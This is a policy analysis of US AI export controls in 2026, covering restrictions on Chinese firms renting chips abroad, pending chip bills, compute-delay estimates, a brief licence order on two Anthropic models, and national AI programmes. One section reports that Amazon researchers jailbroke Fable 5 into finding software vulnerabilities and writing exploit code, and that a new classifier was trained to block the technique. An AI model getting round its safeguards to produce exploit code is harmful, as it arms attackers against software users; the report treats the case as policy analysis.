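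### Recommender systems and data centres in Virginia

The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts that an app shows its users. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must not generate new content.

This exemption could cover a large share of the rented chips. DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites and gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. ByteDance needs many chips to recommend videos, but it also develops AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs. McGuire said a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". A strict reading would exclude any cluster used for both jobs, but BIS would have to establish what the chips were doing at any given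 time.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Johor could rent one in Virginia if an operator there would accept it as a customer. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this, but the gap comes from the law behind the rule, under which BIS regulates exports, and a chip in Virginia has not left the country.

### The dispute over legal authority

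The 2018 Act gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. To cover data centres that already have their chips, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

BIS weakened its case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale infers from this support that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill's supporters in the House also described it as an expansion of BIS's authority.

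The licence requirement for new shipments is easier to defend in court than the duties on existing operators. BIS has long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with an item, and a supplier that sends chips to Malaysia is exporting them even if the final customer only rents them. If a court struck down the operators' duties, much of the rented computing power that Chinese developers use today would stay available to them. Even then, an operator that wanted more Nvidia chips would have a reason to give up its large Chinese customers, because suppliers would still need a licence to ship to it.

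BIS also maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now says this has always included chips in a data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement in the same month that it was still considering how to deal with rented computing. National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the claim.

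Nvidia has adopted almost the same limit. It told customers it would not sell to companies that rent more than 50% of their chips to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A large data centre could stay within that limit and still exceed the new threshold many times over.

### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering several bills that would settle BIS's authority, improve enforcement or restrict sales further:

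- Remote Access Security Act: BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items directly, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, as Wise reported in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate has not passed it.
- Chip Security Act: the Commerce Department would have to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion.
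- AI Overwatch Act: chipmakers could not sell chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months. The bill also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.
- MATCH Act: the United States would restrict more chipmaking equipment, including deep ultraviolet lithography machines. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before Washington applied its own to their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).
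- Stop Stealing Our Chips Act: people who report smuggling could receive 10–30% of the resulting fines. The bill has passed the Senate and awaits a vote in the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

The Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts are now close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Lawmakers moved to include them in July, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its version of the bill that month by 219 to 206, but a dispute over military action against Iran and the bill's cost held it up in the Senate (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

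On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leading lawmakers to approve adding the three measures to the final text of the defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. However, Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure removed from the previous year's bill.

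The negotiators replaced the MATCH Act's ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a licence requirement. Nvidia had belonged to an industry group that said chip tracking might be infeasible, but it has said it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for government audits. Tracking would help most against smuggling. It would correctly locate a rented chip in Johor but wouldn't identify who was renting it, so BIS would still need the customer checks.

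### How much computing power the rule could remove

ChinaTalk has modelled how far the rule would set back China's frontier compute, which it defines as installed chips, including rented ones, in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Rented chips make up a larger share of frontier compute than of China's overall compute because they tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

The model measures delay as how many months later China reaches a given level of frontier compute with the rule than without it. ChinaTalk finds that the delay by the end of 2028 grows by just over a month for every additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops.

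The share of rented compute that the rule stops depends on how much it covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much leaks through intermediaries. Suppose the rule covers 90% of rented compute, BIS refuses licences for 80% of that, and operators secretly keep renting out 30% of what BIS refused. The rule then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about half, which gives a delay of a little over five months. ChinaTalk's headline figure of six months corresponds to stopping somewhat less than 60%. Uncertainty about this share accounts for about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results, and ChinaTalk calls its estimates of rented compute illustrative.

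The Commerce Department has to enforce the rule, but its bureau BIS stated in *News and Updates* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government, and ChinaTalk reports accusations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled action against diversion.

Nvidia's troubles make enforcement harder to predict. They have increased scrutiny in Congress, but they also showed how close its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is to President Trump.

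Companies have started to react anyway. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of the data-centre company Damac, which provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing, cancelled a $49 million land purchase and gave up its deposit. It had announced the purchase four days earlier. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Aolani wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027.

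If American developers rent the chips that Chinese companies give up, the compute gap will widen because American developers will have more compute and Chinese companies will have less. But people in the industry told Mint that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. In that case, the rule would replace legal renting with smuggling without reducing China's compute.

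### Why a delay in compute is not an equal delay in capability

A country that loses a third of its compute has to increase what remains by half to recover. If its compute doubles every year, this takes seven months. ChinaTalk's model gives a delay of over ten months if the rule stopped all renting. The longer delay would make sense if China's compute grows more slowly than doubling every year, or if rented chips would otherwise have become a larger share of its compute.

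Models can improve while developers wait for chips, because researchers keep finding better methods. The Institute for Progress's estimate that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of lead reflects both, so it can give a rough idea of the effect on capability:

| Share of compute lost | Time to regain it if compute doubles every year | Added lag in capability |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 4 months | 1 month |
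| One-third | 7 months | 2 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 6.5 months |

By this estimate, even a complete end to renting would add only about two months to China's lag if all developers lost the same share. The effect could be larger, since developers need compute for the experiments that produce better methods. It could also be smaller, because followers can learn from published research, distil stronger models or steal their weights, as ChinaTalk points out. However, a developer with a copied model still needs chips to run it for users. The rule could therefore reduce Chinese models' user numbers and revenue more than their quality.

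Some developers will also lose more than others. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. A national average is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the company with the best Chinese model.

### Delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 or more if the company lost all overseas computing power, and that chips available in China could not make up for the loss. In that case, K4 might appear around the middle of 2027.

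An extra six months is far more than the national estimate above, but it is plausible for Moonshot, which prefers overseas providers. By the same formula, Moonshot would have to lose nearly three-quarters of its compute. The forecast comes from an anonymous source and assumes a complete cut-off, but BIS can grant licences and smaller rentals remain legal.

Moonshot was short of chips before the rule. It had approached at least one European data centre about renting 8,000 or more Nvidia chips, mainly to serve users, though it also asked about training. It has since stepped up its search, but the rule applies to all foreign data centres, including those in Europe. Eight thousand B200s would have 24 times the permitted computing power. In the week the rule took effect, The Information reported that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

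Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was already delayed before the rule. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American developers' defences against distillation. The new rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

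Reuters' source said that the defences had slowed Moonshot too, and that the company had turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance. If K4 is late, the rule will therefore be only one possible reason. Some of the loss of rented chips also came before the rule. In early November, after American officials had raised concerns, Oracle called off a deal to rent Tencent a reported 100,000 chips for five years, according to ChinaTalk.

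Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects the two measures to affect different stages of development. Developers use other models' answers mostly in post-training, which refines an existing model, so defences against this should slow intermediate releases first. Limits on rented chips should matter more for pretraining, the large training run that produces a new flagship model. On this view, the rule had little to do with missed releases in November 2026, and its main effect on models should appear during 2027.

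Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether systems built on Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the best American ones at first, but thinks moving to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions.

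## The 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models and national AI programmes

On 12 June 2026, the US government required the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on the same export law that BIS used five months later to restrict rented chips. It applied to Canadians and Germans as well as Chinese users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

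### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The order arrived as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required Anthropic to have a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the US.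 The definition included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and without publishing a rule, as it has done to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited:

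- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act: the Commerce Department may impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations: BIS may require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick gave the risk of such diversion as his reason and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the department had never used its emerging-technology power before.

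On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a licence, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

### How serious was the bypass?

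The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass, or jailbreak, Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code.

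If those tests are right, the technique gave Chinese intelligence only what it could already get from a Chinese model. But the government had a better argument than the Amazon report. Fable 5 contains the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. The two differ only in their safeguards, and Anthropic expects somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that defeats those safeguards broadly.

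The dispute's outcome does little to address that larger risk. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. These promises may help with the next model, but they do not make Fable 5 immune to a broad jailbreak.

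Some observers suspected a political motive. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company sought to rule out its use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. However, Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

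Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the government had relied on its own assessment of the risks. He also said that other departments had not carried out a review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers may show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, a warning that leaves them little real freedom to decline.

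### Controlling chips, weights and use

The United States had controlled exports of AI chips since 2022, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have added model weights. Restricting the use of a running model was new, and it works differently from export controls on chips or weights.

| | Chips | Model weights | Use of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Hardware sent abroad | A copy of the trained parameters | A foreigner's access to the running model |
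| Who notices first | Developers and data centres | Foreign employees and anyone hoping to run a copy | Ordinary users and businesses |
| Effect on what people already have | None, because the chips keep working | None, because a copy keeps working | Access can end the same day |
| Main ways around it | Smuggling and renting | Theft | False accounts and rival models |

A French bank that had bought Nvidia chips in 2025 could have kept using them if Washington had banned further sales a year later, and would have fallen behind only gradually. If it had built its fraud checks on Fable 5, they would have stopped working on the evening of 12 June. Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, point out that buying through a large cloud company gave no protection, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the model's supplier.

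A control on weights would not have achieved this, because a closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers while customers send requests and receive answers. Rozenshtein observes that such a control would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Restricting use is also easier to reverse than restricting weights, since the developer can switch access back on. But the developer has to know who its users are. In June Anthropic did not, so Washington could cut off foreigners only by cutting off Americans too. Using such an order to put pressure on a particular country would therefore also harm American users, though less so if developers started verifying nationality.

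### Is an answer from a model an export?

A control on use also has a weaker legal basis than one on chips, because only text crosses the border when someone abroad queries Fable 5.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. But the law requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model releases neither, since the user never sees its weights, architecture or code. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

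The essay considers the objection that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. It replies that engineers can also, with much effort, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exempt that version from the deemed-export rule. Distillation is a good policy reason to watch Chinese accounts, but it does not explain a ban that covered all foreigners worldwide.

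Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be a controlled export. That would justify requiring a licence for such answers. To justify blocking all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

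Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

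### What allied governments concluded

The G7 leaders met in France five days after the order, with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind present. President Macron welcomed Washington's recognition of the dangers of frontier models but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation failed. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson who said the episode proved that the EU must strengthen its technological sovereignty.

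European leaders also asked for access. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe and the United States already use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems, so both benefit if Europeans can use the best models safely (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)). In late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)). European leaders evidently did not think they could respond to the restrictions by moving away from the United States.

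Two think tanks expected customers to switch suppliers. CEPA argued that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* said countries would probably turn to Chinese AI. The order gave customers a reason to switch, but neither think tank provided figures on how many did, and an outage of under three weeks may have been too short for many to bother.

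The order matters more to allies because it was not an isolated case. In October 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic stopped the institute's review of Mythos 5.1, and that the White House reversed course after a British minister lobbied against the request. The institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release and published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with its American counterpart in July, so if it could lose access, few other foreign organisations can count on keeping theirs.

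### *Sovereign by necessity?*

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, ask what a country without a frontier developer can do about this. Their argument is about cyber defence. In 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. Defenders will need similar models to find and repair weaknesses first. But a government can lose access to American models overnight, while attackers can run open-weight models or rent closed ones through ordinary accounts. A country could therefore face attacks by near-frontier AI without frontier AI to defend itself.

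They acknowledge that this danger lies mostly in the future. Known AI-assisted attacks have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They think a poor country would gain more from fixing those weaknesses than from training a model. Much of their evidence on AI-run attacks comes from Anthropic, which was reporting on the misuse of its own product.

Their case against national frontier models rests on two trends. The compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Suppose a model cost $50 million to train in 2023. After three years, or four and a half halvings, matching it would cost a little over $2 million, which a determined government could afford. A new frontier model would by then cost between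 $700 million and $2.1 billion, and the price would still be rising every year.

They therefore recommend buying the parts that a country can afford:

| What a country could build | What it provides | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computing for running models | A fallback for government and critical infrastructure if access to foreign models ends | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
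| Adapted open-weight models | Better service in national languages and specialised fields | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skilled staff | The ability to judge and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Legal control of data and systems | Protection of sensitive data and the power to audit | Modest, mainly legal costs |
| Frontier training | Independence from foreign developers | Billions of dollars, rising every year |

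The first estimate is realistic. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run K3, which would cost about $4.5 million at the $70,000 per chip that DePue assumed for Blackwell clusters. Ten such systems would cost about $45 million and could keep important government work going during an outage, though they would not serve a whole population.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a website that distributes them can close as suddenly as a paid service. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on their use, which worried American start-ups and large technology companies. An ally pressed to adopt similar limits could lose these models as a fallback along with its main supplier. Even without such limits, the fallback is weakest in hacking, the ability most important to the paper's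 argument. K3 came close to American models in programming but did much worse in the hacking tests.

The paper compares frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The comparison explains why allies want alternatives but understates how hard it is to succeed, because a second navigation system stays useful as long as it gives accurate positions, while a second frontier developer has to keep up with models that improve every few months.

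They also propose that allies seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and guaranteed exemptions through diplomacy. The 26 June letter shows that Washington can write exemptions quickly, but the first ones went to American organisations.

### Britain, France, India and Japan

At the G7 meeting, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, urged democracies to produce "also the second most capable AI", a position China now holds. They are far from doing so. All fifty top-ranked models come from the United States and China, according to CNAS figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and the two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

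**Britain** has strong researchers but no frontier developer of its own, since Google's parent company owns DeepMind. A consortium of British companies is building an open-weight national model and planned to release it in late 2026. Public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaflops within a year of the government's January 2025 plan, mainly because of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with Nvidia chips. Twenty-one exaflops equal at most about 21,000 H100s, or half that if the figure refers to 8-bit operations. Even 21,000 H100s would be little more than 1% of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025. That is about the same as Liang's figure for DeepSeek, but universities also use Britain's public capacity.

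The government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030. It is also investing £500 million through a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies. Woodward and Rogoyski find no claim in its official documents that these investments will let the country match the frontier. The government wants a skilled workforce and the domestic capacity to run and test models.

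**France** has more ambitious goals. Macron has tried to make it an AI power, and its leading developer, Mistral, trains its own general-purpose models. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gave the open-weight Mistral Large 4 a score of 26 in November 2026. In the same month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and China's K3.1 Pro scored 47. If all three scores come from the same set of tests, Mistral trails the American leader by more than twice as much as the best Chinese developer does.

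Export controls cannot explain this result, because French companies have been free to buy American chips throughout. Moonshot had about 300 employees when it released K3, and DePue estimated that some of the clusters behind recent Chinese models cost $200–300 million. A rich European country could afford that. Mistral's position suggests that money for a single cluster and permission to buy chips are not enough. Chinese developers may have gained more from distillation, or from a larger pool of engineers who have trained such models before, but the scores do not show which.

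The EU plans to support European developers with four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 chips. Even five sites would have fewer chips in total than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. If the chips were B300s, one site would equal about 354,000 H100s, a fifth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But one site would have more than 20 times as many chips as DePue estimates were in the cluster behind K3, so Europe could have enough hardware for a near-frontier model if it gave one capable team most of a site. Europe will have to import the chips, however, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

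**India** has a different aim. The government supports models such as Sarvam's, which are trained on Indian languages for use in health care and education. Their success depends on serving people whom American models serve badly, so rankings of general capability are a poor measure of it. India's new supercomputer uses American chips and UAE funding. Large Indian companies still buy American models for general work. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees.

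Japan may be closer to the frontier. In June, officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected. But the officials were anonymous, and their claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that two months earlier no Japanese model was in the top fifty. Epoch AI also describes the United States and China as "far ahead of everyone else". Japan and the UAE account for over two-thirds of disclosed government spending on national AI, so Japan has the means to try. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its aim as a domestic fallback in selected areas, within global supply chains.

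### From American models to American chips

None of these programmes has added a frontier competitor, and only France's is clearly meant to. They can reduce dependence on American models for routine work, such as sorting security alerts or answering questions in Hindi, where a model a year behind is good enough. They do little for users who need the best available models, which are the ones Washington withdrew.

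National AI programmes increase dependence on American chips. CNAS found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of these partners were American. It concluded that governments that build national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly end up relying on another part of the American supply chain.

Relying on US-licensed chips is still safer than relying on access to Anthropic's models. A government that owns its chips and has stored a model's weights can keep using both after a new export order. It would then have years to find other chips, perhaps from Huawei, whereas Anthropic's customers had no notice. But it would need more chips to train better models or serve more users, and the United States could refuse to license them.

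## The national-security argument for an American lead

American officials have defended both the chip controls and the sale of H200s to China as ways to keep the United States ahead in AI. Both policies rest on the claim that AI will determine which states are powerful and that the United States must therefore lead. The argument has changed a good deal since 2022, and its supporters disagree about what a lead is for.

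### Five versions of the argument

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued its first broad chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a new aim for export controls. Under the earlier "sliding scale" policy, the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He was concerned with military and intelligence capabilities as well as prosperity, and he wanted subsidies for chip factories and easier immigration for scientists alongside the controls. He also thought controls could "impose costs on adversaries", citing sanctions that he said had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment.

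Unlike a sliding scale, Sullivan's standard doesn't define when a chip is old enough to sell, because any sale that helps a rival makes the lead smaller than it could be.

Sullivan treated AI as one important technology among several. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, based the case for a lead on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He wanted the lead to secure military dominance, protect democracy and leave time for safety work. He therefore proposed guarding AI laboratories against Chinese spies, building the largest data centres in the United States rather than in "dictatorships that offer easy money", and having AI companies work with the military.

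Five months later, the 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, unanimously recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as AI at least as good as humans at every cognitive task. Under the proposal, Congress would fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders ahead of others. The recommendation treats AGI leadership as the goal and does not specify how the United States would use it. The freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare".

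The Trump administration put more weight on market share. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the president called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The administration therefore wanted to remove obstacles to AI development at home and promote American chips, models and standards abroad. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls.

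Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, quantifies the lead as 12 to 24 months in the capability of the best models. Anthropic wants democracies to write the rules for AI before the Chinese Communist Party can use it for repression on a scale that human enforcers could not manage. It asks the US government to stop chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. In its preferred scenario for 2028, China gets each new capability a year or two after the United States. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese companies and the military put them to use faster than Americans do.

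The full argument for a lead has four premises:

- Power: the state that first has the most advanced AI gains a decisive advantage.
- Durability: the United States can stay ahead long enough to use that advantage.
- Rivalry: China is racing for the same thing.
- Safety: the outcome is safer if the United States leads.

Sullivan's version of the argument requires less, because a modest military advantage would justify restricting some chips. Justifying a national programme to build AGI, or a decision to give up safety rules for speed, requires all four premises.

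### How decisive a lead would be

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can be militarily decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 of its tanks and lost only 31. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because billions of automated researchers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

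A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold acceleration. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary progress, which matches the lower end of Aschenbrenner's Gulf War estimate. The six to seven months by which Chinese models have recently trailed would be worth five or six years, a large advantage but not enough for an army to win in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI improves itself quickly enough, and he expects superintelligence to find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Nobody can test such claims yet. Weapons also have to be manufactured and deployed, which research alone does not speed up, though he expects robots to solve that problem.

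There is better evidence for a smaller claim, that even a short lead is useful in cybersecurity because a flaw that defenders repair stays repaired after the rival catches up. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser, who had early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to find ways into American infrastructure. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 also found that it was far behind in hacking ability, although it was only months behind in most respects.

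The country with the best AI model may not gain the most power from AI. In Anthropic's worse scenario, the balance of power shifts towards China even though American models remain slightly better, because China uses its models more widely. A policy that protects only the lead in models could therefore preserve that lead without securing the advantage that justified the policy.

### How long a lead could last

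In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that AI leads disappear within months. The paper cites figures showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. Meanwhile, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

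These figures overstate how much China caught up. When the best models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if they still differ on harder tasks. Abiri also cites the falling cost of matching an old model, but by then the leader has a better one. The United States can keep a lead, but it can't keep any particular capability to itself for long. If China always trailed by six months, it would still acquire every American capability six months late.

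Anthropic attributes China's closeness to the United States in AI to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and thinks closing these routes could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months of lead per doubling of the compute advantage, an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months, and only if distillation stops completely. A 12-month lead would require a 13-fold advantage, and a 24-month lead would require almost 170-fold.

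The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but reaching the upper end would take more than additional chips. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and their models will increasingly help build the next ones. The 3.25-month rate could therefore be too low. But Anthropic also reports that Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own research, so they would share some of the benefit.

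Aschenbrenner was less confident that limiting China's access to chips would hold it back. In 2024 he thought China's existing manufacturing process was good enough, and estimated that Huawei's chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He expected electricity to become the main constraint, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. So far, Huawei's output has been too low to support his view. He also wondered why the United States was not restricting high-bandwidth memory. BIS restricted it six months later, and the supply of this memory is now the tightest limit on Huawei's production.

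### What Beijing is pursuing

The claim that China is racing for AGI has the weakest support. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted to use AI throughout the economy, including in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, with special priority for robots (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) likewise describes Beijing's discussion of AI as less abstract than Washington's. The Chinese government's targets for 2030 are an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries.

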